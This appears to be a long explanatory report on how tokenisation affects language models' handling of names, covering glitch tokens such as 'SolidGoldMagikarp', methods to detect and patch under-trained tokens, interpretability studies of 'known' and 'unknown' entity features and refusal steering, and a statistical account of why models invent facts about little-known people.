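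Tang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tokens by deleting the merges that created them, but accidentally split some working words that depended on the same merges. After the deletions, 6.48% of previously working tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and 9.73% in Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of three tests: repeating the text, spelling it and giving its length. In Qwen, for example, "Infrastructure" went from one token to three and began to fail. The percentages overstate the problem for copying, because a token also failed if the model repeated it perfectly but miscounted its letters.

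### Whole names and cut-up names

If splitting a name into several tokens seriously impaired a model's ability to process it, answers about people with such names should be less accurate. The closest studies of names did not measure this accuracy.

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about social situations, where the name should make no difference. For each name, they recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead BERT, a 2018 Google model. The patterns for one-token names were different enough from those for names with more tokens that a simple program could usually tell the two groups apart, even when all the names were typical of Black women. Race and gender also had effects when the number of tokens was the same. The results were weaker for two other models of that period, including GPT-2, which splits "Nancy"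 into "N" and "ancy", while BERT keeps it whole.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models with 200 single-token names, each paired with a name of two or three tokens that was similar in length, number of bearers and typical race and gender. Each prompt gave identical facts about a person, such as a job applicant's grades and experience, and ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then read the probabilities of various adjectives from a middle layer of the model. In the hiring prompts, about two percentage points of probability shifted towards words like "competent" and "reliable" when the name was a single token. In the medical prompts, a similar amount shifted towards "worried" and "ill", so the models did not simply favour single-token names.

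These are averages over three models, and most of the effect came from Qwen3-4B. The differences were small for Llama and close to zero for Mistral's model, where they were slightly negative for loan applications. By the last layer, which determines the next token, the hiring and medical differences had reversed. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting caused these differences. They could match names on the number of Florida voters who have them, but not on how often the names appeared in the models' training data, and a name that is rare in that data is likely to be both split and poorly learned.

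Pawar and colleagues measured accuracy on whole questions, not names. They tested four models on seven kinds of task, making 28 combinations, and scored how badly each tokeniser split the words in each question. In 17 combinations, the questions the model got wrong had significantly worse scores. But the score also counted how surprising each piece was in context, so it partly measured whether the question contained unexpected words. A plain count of split words gave a significant result in only 12 combinations, and in three others the correctly answered questions had significantly more split words. Pawar and colleagues call splitting a weak cause and say they have established only a correlation.

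### How well models cope with unusual splits

The strongest evidence against blaming the tokeniser comes from the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, because it changed only how the text was split. Any text can be split in many ways with the same vocabulary. For example, "cat" might be one token, or "c" and "at", or three letters, but a tokeniser always picks the same split. Zheng and colleagues overrode that choice for entire questions on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills. One version split the text at random into smaller pieces than usual, and the other split it into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

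| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had never been trained on such splits, and developers now use much larger models. Of these three, the model with the best normal scores also kept the most of its performance. On TriviaQA, a quiz with many questions about people and places, Qwen and OLMo both scored 70.0% with normal tokens. With random splits, Qwen scored 69.0% and OLMo 47.8%. But Qwen lost 16.8 points on a test of who or what a pronoun refers to.

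The ability to handle oddly split words seems to come from the second stage of training, in which a model learns to answer a user's message. Models trained only to continue text appeared to recognise the words, but treated the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, in sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear". Models with the later training answered fluently, using normal tokens. Chatbots have had this training, so an oddly split name in an otherwise ordinary prompt should disrupt their answers only slightly.

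Chatbots may still handle rare names badly. The experiment split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a rare name is split in its normal way, but the model may have no information about the person. If a chatbot invents a career for somebody called Emilee, the shortage of text about her is a more likely cause than the split between "Emi" and "lee".

### Why a bad split doesn't stop an answer

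A tokeniser that starts from bytes has a token for every byte, so it can represent any name. The model processes those tokens like any others, and the formula for choosing the next token always gives it something to choose from. If the name is split into unhelpful pieces, the model is more likely to choose badly, and the user gets a miscounted letter, a misspelt name or facts about somebody else. The model that wrote "aam glade", for example, kept writing. A model can end its answer early by choosing the end token, but the user would then see a short answer and could continue the chat.

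A bad split therefore doesn't explain why six names ended the chat in ChatGPT but caused no trouble through the API. A fault in one token should also have been less consistent, because GPT-4's tokeniser can give a name different tokens after a space, a bracket or a hyphen. Someone asking about (David Mayer) in brackets, for example, might have received an ordinary biography.

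## Names that became tokens the model never learned

Splitting a name into pieces usually causes only small errors. Much stranger errors can occur when the tokeniser keeps a name whole but the model has hardly ever seen the resulting token in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the user name of somebody on the discussion site Reddit. (Magikarp is a fish in the Pokémon games.)

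In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models that anyone can download. Most clusters contained tokens with related meanings, but the tokens closest to the centres were often odd strings with no obvious connection to the rest of the cluster, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.) When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

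Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared by asking a version of GPT-3 to repeat each one. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. In 241 cases the model was "merely confused", usually by a fragment of a longer word, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They called the other 133 "truly weird".

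| Token to repeat | Model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | "182" |
| " guiActiveUn" | ChatGPT | "reception" |
| " guiActiveUn" | GPT-3 | "You are a banana." |
| "StreamerBot" | GPT-3 | "You're a jerk." |
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | GPT-3 | "S-A-N-M-A-K-E-R-E" |
| " petertodd" | GPT-3 | "N-U-T-M-A-N" |

GPT-3 also produced replies that look like refusals, such as "I can't say that" and "You are not authorized to access this information". Nobody had any reason to train a model to decline the word "StreamerBot", so these were more likely stock replies to a request the model could not interpret. ChatGPT most often stopped after the opening quotation mark, which resembles what happened with "David Mayer" in 2024, but without the error message.

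ChatGPT appeared to handle the tokens properly by 14 February 2023, within weeks of their discovery, and OpenAI has since replaced both the models and their vocabulary.

### How a user name got into the vocabulary

Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* worked out in the comments where many of the names came from. Several were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. Willison (2023) gives a total of 163,477 for davidjl123. One reader found a copy of the forum's leaderboard in a code repository, and it included SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo and Smartstocks.

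OpenAI apparently built the vocabulary from a sample of text in which these names were frequent, so byte-pair encoding merged each into a single token. OpenAI then trained the models on different, more carefully chosen text. Leaving out comments that contain only a number would have been an obvious choice, and it would also have removed the commenters' names.

This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI has not published either body of text, but there is good evidence for it. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how often GPT-2's tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with those already known to cause trouble, and most of the rare tokens its author tested behaved the same way.

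The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text used to train its tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could trace some of its odd tokens to individual files. Several long ones came from a single document that repeats a passage of dummy Latin, written without spaces, to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another, "Ostschwizertütsch" (a Swiss German dialect), came from one file of solutions to a word game. A string that is rare across the internet can still get its own token, and it may be enough for one file to repeat it many times.

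Few of the strings on Rumbelow and Watkins's list are recognisable as people's names. Two that are, " petertodd" and " gmaxwell", are the user names of Bitcoin developers. A commenter who said he was one of the two guessed that the text sample used to build the tokeniser included abusive Reddit comments about them, and that OpenAI later removed such comments from the training text. He had no inside information, and it is equally possible that nobody at OpenAI noticed the names.

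GPT-3 did seem to have learned something about Peter Todd. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that its training data included his website, because it sometimes produced text similar to his writing. In ordinary prose his name is "Peter Todd", two common words with their own tokens, so the model can learn about him without ever encountering the single token " petertodd". The fault is therefore much more likely to affect user names, product names and names in computer code than people's legal names.

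### What training does to a token that never appears

Many models store two lists of numbers for each token *i*, an embedding *eᵢ* for input and another list, *uᵢ*, for output. The model takes the dot product of *uᵢ* and *h*, the list of numbers the last layer outputs, to get the token's score, *sᵢ* = *uᵢ* · *h*.

During training, software measures the model's error *L* on a batch of text and computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each number in the model changed slightly. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For an embedding, the gradient is a sum:

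gradient of *eᵢ* = Σ *gₜ*, over the positions *t* where token *i* occurs

Here *gₜ* is the gradient that reaches position *t* from the rest of the model. If the token doesn't occur in the batch, the sum has no terms and the embedding's gradient is zero. A token that never occurs in the training text therefore keeps the random embedding it started with.

Usually it also shrinks. Most developers apply weight decay, which pulls numbers towards zero at every step to stop them growing too large. In the common version, with a learning rate *η* and a decay setting *λ*, each step without a gradient changes the embedding to

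*eᵢ* ← (1 − *ηλ*) *eᵢ*

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000. After 100,000 steps, the fraction left is

(1 − 0.0001 × 0.1)^100,000 = 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

After 500,000 steps, less than 1% remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the embedding shrinks more slowly. If the learning rate in the first example fell steadily to zero, about 61% would remain.

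Shrinking changes the size of the embedding but not its direction, which is still random. Many models also rescale each layer's input, so a shrunken embedding can still have a strong effect. The later layers then process it as if it stood for whatever it resembles, which is probably why a model treated a user name as "distribute".

The output list has the opposite problem, because training changes it all the time. Its gradient at each position is

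gradient of *uᵢ* = (P(*i*) − *yᵢ*) *h*

where P(*i*) is the probability the model gave to token *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that token really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never comes next, *yᵢ* is always 0, so the gradient is always a positive multiple of *h*. Moving against the gradient lowers the token's score in similar contexts. This happens at every position in the training text, whichever other token is correct there. Each push is small, because P(*i*) starts at around one in 50,000 and then falls, but no push ever goes the other way.

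To repeat such a token, a model would have to map a meaningless embedding to an output that training has steadily made less likely. It could in principle write the same text with smaller tokens, and some readers did coax ChatGPT into writing " Skydragon". But this requires information about the token's spelling, which a model normally learns from text that contains the token.

An experiment in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) supports this account. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models examples of strings being copied, then asked them to copy 85 of the odd tokens. All three did noticeably worse than on ordinary words or on nonsense strings of letters and digits. The models could copy text they had never seen, as long as it was made of tokens they had learned.

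Some models, including GPT-2, use the same list for input and output. An unseen token's embedding then does not stay at its random start, because every training update on the output side also moves it. This may explain why, in the follow-up post's measurements, the odd tokens' distance from the average of all embeddings differed between models. In GPT-J, which has separate lists, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the average, compared with 1.00 for a typical token, as one would expect if decay had shrunk its embedding almost to nothing. In the largest GPT-2, which has only one list, many of the odd tokens were among the farthest from the average. But in the smallest GPT-2 they were among the closest, so sharing a list can't be the whole explanation.

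### Why a near spelling usually works

In early 2023, a LessWrong user asked ChatGPT about two spellings of the same name. ChatGPT sensibly described the Pokémon fish and suggested what "solid gold" might mean when he wrote "SolidGoldMagiKarp", with a capital K, but when he wrote "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied that it was unclear what he meant by "disperse".

The merges that build the long token don't apply to the spelling with a capital K, so the tokeniser splits the name into several shorter pieces, probably including common ones such as "Gold". Those pieces appeared often and in many contexts in the training data, so the model can infer a meaning from them. The result looks like exact string matching, although no part of the system searches for the name.

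The character before a string can also affect whether the model repeats it correctly. Another tester found that GPT-3 repeated ForgeModLoader, part of a tool for modifying the game Minecraft, without trouble unless it was in quotation marks. The vocabulary contained that string only without a leading space. When it followed a space in a list of words, the tokeniser would therefore have had to use other tokens, but directly after a quotation mark it could use the faulty one.

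A different spelling does not always avoid the error. If the user asks about davidjl123, the tokeniser separates the letters from the digits and still produces the faulty token " davidjl". One reader found that ChatGPT either broke off or misread that longer name. Removing the space in front of SolidGoldMagikarp might not have worked either, because "GoldMagikarp" is also on the list of weird tokens. A variant works only when all its pieces are tokens that the model learned properly.

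### Finding such tokens without guessing

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, and a wrong answer may have causes other than an unlearned token. Land and Bartolo developed a faster, three-step method that looks for the traces training leaves in the model's weights.

1. **Check the tokeniser.** The program turns each token into text and then back into tokens. If the same token doesn't come back, ordinary text can never produce it, and the program sets it aside. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character.
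2. **Rank the rest.** If the model has separate input and output lists, the program ranks tokens by the size of their embeddings, since weight decay shrinks those that never occur. If the lists are shared, it compares each token's output list with those of tokens already known to be unused.
3. **Test the most suspicious 2%.** The program gives the model three very repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. If the probability of the suspect token never reaches 1%, the program counts it as confirmed.

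The size of an embedding in the second step is its ordinary length:

‖*eᵢ*‖ = √(*eᵢ*₁² + *eᵢ*₂² + … )

For the comparison with unused tokens, the program first averages the output lists of *n* such tokens to get a reference *r*, then computes a distance:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *uⱼ*

*Cᵢ* = 1 − (*uᵢ* · *r*) / (‖*uᵢ*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure works because all unseen tokens receive nearly the same updates during training, so their output lists end up pointing the same way. A token with a distance close to 0 was probably unseen too.

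Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose developers published how often each token occurred in the training text. All the measures tracked those counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Testing the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2% added only a few confirmed tokens, bringing the total to 191.

The method depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without it, so the embeddings of unseen tokens didn't shrink and only the output lists were informative. The software behind GPT-NeoX applied decay only to embeddings in use, but unseen tokens still had smaller embeddings than the rest.

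The table gives the results for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
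| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

The first four rows are the best evidence that the problem comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but had different training text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the test did not confirm in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from the model's training text, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo took its tokeniser from GPT-NeoX but was trained on other text, and 178 failed.

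The count also depends on the model. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed tokens, possibly because it is worse at copying anything unusual. Across all the models, confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

Other researchers have since built tools that use different signals to find faulty tokens. GlitchHunter (2024) groups tokens by their embeddings, because faulty ones tend to lie close together, and tests whether the model can repeat the suspect tokens, spell them and count their letters. GlitchProber (2024) examines activations in the model's middle layers and is designed to correct abnormal ones while the model runs. GlitchMiner, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, searches for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain, then checks whether the model can repeat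 them.

### Reports from newer models

Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of a commercial chatbot, but they can test tokens that failed in similar models. Land and Bartolo put suspect strings into a list of supposed passwords and asked each chatbot to reformat the list without changing anything. Every OpenAI model they tried from before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong, and some of these models also failed to detect any difference between the original and the wrong copy. Claude 2.1 had trouble with a few strings, but those strings didn't affect the Claude 3 models, which probably use a different tokeniser.

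GPT-4 still had trouble with one of the Reddit names in June 2023. Willison reported that when users asked it to repeat " davidjl", it produced "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Those answers share some letters with the name, so the model had apparently learned a little about the token, but not enough to spell it.

A new vocabulary removes the old faulty tokens but can add others. GPT-4o's vocabulary contained phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. One of its tokens, the single character 頃, appeared to make the model end its answer. An under-trained token can therefore cut an answer short even when no filter is involved.

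DeepSeek's models had similar faults in early 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes tests in which the models were asked to repeat single tokens. They sometimes mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji and other times for a mathematical expression.

The evidence for the newest commercial models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one online post for each. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endlessly repeated tokens, which can have other causes.

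Tang and colleagues' own tests on models with public weights are more informative. Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, or about 7%. Adding the tokens that it could repeat but not spell or measure brings the total to 29,451, almost 12%. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests are stricter, giving the model one attempt and no long series of examples to copy. Many of the failures are probably word fragments like "bsite", which the model has seen often but almost never on their own.

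One of their examples is close to the problem with names. "Fort Awesome" is a company that makes icons for websites, and "fortawesome" is a single token. When the prompt contained "fort awesome", the model described an icon library, but when it contained "fortawesome", the model described a game about building forts. The second answer was wrong but fluent, and a user who didn't already know the company would have had no reason to try the other spelling.

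### Repairing a token from outside the model

A company that discovers a faulty token can train the model further on text containing it, but that is expensive and may change other behaviour. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch instead keeps a table of faulty tokens, each with a replacement made of other tokens that spell exactly the same text. When a faulty token appears in a prompt, the software swaps in the replacement before the model receives it, so neither the model nor the tokeniser has to change.

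The difficult part is choosing the replacement, because the same string can be cut up in many ways and some work much better than others. GlitchPatch does this in advance, once for each faulty token:

1. It lists the possible splits, using only tokens that passed all the tests of repetition, spelling and length.
2. It ranks them by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, failed in some extra tests. It keeps the best eight.
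3. It puts each of the eight into three test prompts and rejects any that fails one.
4. It scores the remaining splits on 12 further prompts and picks the highest score.
5. It tests the winner on four new prompts and adds it to the table only if it passes them all.

The score in the fourth step is

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*M* − 0.02*A*/8

*F* is the number of prompts that the original token failed and the replacement passes. *R* is the number that the original passed and the replacement fails, and *M* is the total number that the original passed. *A* is the number of tokens the replacement adds, capped at eight. Suppose the original token passes six of twelve prompts, and a three-token replacement fixes five of the other six but breaks one that had passed. Its score is 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.04/8, or about 0.08, which is above the minimum of 0.05. If the replacement broke two, the score would be negative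 and GlitchPatch would keep the original token.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They compared it with three earlier tools that change something inside the model.

| Tool | What it changes | Faulty tokens repaired | Average preparation | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% | 2.2 hours | About 9% |
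| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of the faulty tokens | 58.4% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the prompt | 85.1% | 0.9 hours | Less than 0.1% |

The preparation times are for a machine with eight A100 processors. Unlike the researchers' earlier attempt to delete merges, GlitchPatch cannot damage tokens that already worked, because they aren't in its table. The results come from the tool's developers, and no one has published an independent test.

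Much of the improvement comes from choosing the split carefully. Undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of the faulty tokens in three of the models. Cutting them into single characters or bytes repaired about half, even with no limit on length. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens had no replacement at all, mostly single bytes and other very short units.

Models cannot always use a repaired token well. Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models in more realistic tasks, and about a third of the attempts still failed after repair. Repair raised the share of relevant answers from 43.7% to 69.3% for questions about something whose name contained the token, and raised accuracy from 39.5% to 65.7% for copying a whole sentence.

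The benefit for an average user would be small. In four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, only 1.5% of the questions contained a token in the table. In the 489 such cases across all ten models, GlitchPatch corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The repair matters far more to someone whose user name or product is one of the faulty tokens, because every question about it contains that token. The company must install the repair, and must rebuild the table whenever it changes the model. Until the repair is installed, the user can try writing the name with a space or different capitalisation.

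## How a model decides whether it knows a name

A model can repeat a name and still have no facts about the person. If a user asks where that person was born, the model may decline to answer or invent a birthplace. Since 2024, researchers have found features in several models that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. Changing these features changes how often the model declines to answer.

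### Finding the features

If *x* is the list of numbers for a token at one of the model's layers, a feature is a direction in the space of such lists. In practice this means a fixed list *d*, which the model adds to *x* in a larger amount when some property is present and in a smaller amount, or not at all, when it is absent. If *aⱼ* is the amount of feature *j*, called its activation, then apart from a constant

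*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to turn *x* into a much longer list of activations and then to rebuild *x* from it. If *x̂* is the rebuilt list, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · (number of activations above zero)

The second term forces the network to use few features at once. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies an autoencoder with 32,768 features to a small Qwen model, and only 50 of them are active at a time. With so few active, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable property. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label is their interpretation.

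Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders to study Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested whether the model could complete facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

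They then gave every feature a separation score, which is the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. To avoid picking a feature that worked only for basketball players, they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. The best features were in the middle layers. The table shows names on which the top two features of the smaller Gemma model were active.

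| "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown (an invented player) |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

Adding one letter to "Jordan" changed which feature responded. The features are far from reliable, though. On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training, the "unknown" feature was active for only 53% in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. Some of the titles may also belong to older songs.

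The features might instead register only how predictable a token is, since " Jordan" is a likely word after "Michael" and a rare surname isn't. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the token's probability. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the features are inactive on at least 97% of tokens, which keeps any correlation low. The tokens on which the "unknown" feature was active also tended to be less predictable.

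### Switching the features on and off

A feature that is active when a model declines may have nothing to do with the refusal. To test for a causal effect, researchers use steering, which adds extra feature to the model's numbers while it runs:

*x*′ = *x* + *αd*

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions of the models as they responded to sets of 100 questions about unknown names. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, such as a statement that the model had no access to real-time information.

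The evidence that the "unknown" feature causes refusals is better than the evidence that the "known" feature prevents them. In the smaller Gemma model, adding the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% in all four categories and made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

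The amounts added were also large, about twice the length of the list *x*. Replies to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, an American basketball player of the 1950s, show the effect of adding more of the "unknown" feature.

| *α* | Reply from Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 200 | It has no access to such information |
| 400 | It could not find a player of that name |
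| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 | It takes him for "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |

Without steering, the model invented a birthplace, perhaps because the surname looks German. With moderate steering, it gave a sensible refusal, and with stronger steering, it treated the name as a misspelling of another.

The "unknown" feature does more than add a refusal at the end. When a Gemma model recalls a fact, its early layers collect information about the whole name at the name's last token, and parts of later layers copy the relevant facts to the place where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such part carries "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". These parts draw less on the name when it is unknown, and adding the "unknown" feature had the same effect even for names the model knew. The feature seems to weaken recall as well as encourage refusal. (In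 the larger Gemma model, the top "unknown" feature did this reliably in only one of ten comparisons, although the runner-up did it in nine.)

The autoencoders were trained on the base versions of the models, before developers tuned them as chatbots. The distinction between known and unknown names therefore existed before tuning, and Ferrando and colleagues infer that tuning used it to produce refusals. They caution that the result may apply only to recalling facts, and that their sorting of names was rough because a model can guess a fact about somebody it doesn't know.

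### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same decision in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then graphs how the features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the example of Michael Batkin, a name that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". A base model learns to do this because the name of a sport usually comes next in its training text. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

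The graph suggested that Haiku declines to answer by default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthen this group. A famous name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow Haiku to answer.

| Question to Haiku | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
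|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppressed | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Partly suppressed | Names a famous paper that he didn't write |

The reply about Karpathy shows how this process can produce a false answer. Haiku had learned a lot about Karpathy, so his name activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. That was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. It then gave a plausible guess, a landmark paper in his field. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features, Haiku declined to answer.

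They also ran the experiment in the other direction. Activating the "known" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although it should have been if the simple account were right. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

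### A model that answers by default

Not all models share Haiku's default. Kazei asked three small models from Alibaba, Google and Meta 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Most were about events after the models' training, and the rest were about famous or obscure facts.

Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about those later events. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got about two-thirds wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. In this model, a recent date in the question seems to trigger a refusal, while an obscure subject doesn't. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was much more cautious, declining 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 37% for Qwen.

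Kazei attributes the difference to tuning, because Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such stage. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training text.

Steering had a limited effect on Qwen. Steering it strongly towards refusal made all 30 previously wrong answers begin with typical refusal words, usually "As of" (as in "As of my knowledge cutoff"). But only nine ended as refusals, because the model often went on to give an answer anyway. Forcing it to begin with those words, without steering, gave about the same result. When Kazei steered 30 refusals the other way, 23 became wrong answers and hardly any became right ones, so the model had rarely known the answers it refused to give.

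The results come from one researcher and very small models. The Qwen model itself graded the answers, although its grades agreed fairly well with those from one of Google's models, which checked all 784. The results are still good reason not to assume that every chatbot declines to answer when it doesn't recognise a name.

### Why facts about little-known people are often invented

These studies show how a model can suppress a guess, but not why it guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason. Their standard example is a birthday, which nobody can work out from a name. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

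Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Six are about Anna, two are about Ben, and Carla and Dev have one each. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements:

*sr* = 2/10 = 20%

This number is an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If you remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should be about people who aren't in the text. A model trained on the text can only guess those birthdays, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

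The full bound says that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

error ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training statements. *δ* measures how miscalibrated the model is by comparing how often it produces the statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in the training text. Standard base-model training tends to bring *δ* close to zero.

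The term with *N* allows for chance, and it is so large for small samples that the formula gives no information about a text of ten statements. The table keeps the singleton rate at 20% and sets *δ* to zero.

| Training statements | Allowance for chance | Error rate must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | No information |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The bound is an average over all birthday questions, including the many about famous people, which models seldom get wrong. Most of the errors concern people who appear rarely or never in the training text. This group includes someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the private citizen whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, although the theorem covers single facts, not invented life stories.

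Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that didn't include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that earlier bound gives no information once the training text is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it. The 2025 formula doesn't have this problem, since its allowance for chance shrinks as the text grows. But it assumes the facts are completely arbitrary and each can be written in only one way.

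The theorem also doesn't mean that chatbots must invent facts. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated to its training text. Tuning can make a model reply this way more often, as it did with Haiku and Llama.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use for the guessing that remains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while an honest admission earns nothing. They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs nine points and a right one earns one, a model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only when

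*p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.9

The paper's argument about incentives is sound, but it includes no experiment that trains a model under the new scoring to see whether it invents less. The paper notes that web search helps, but that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

### What one changed letter should do

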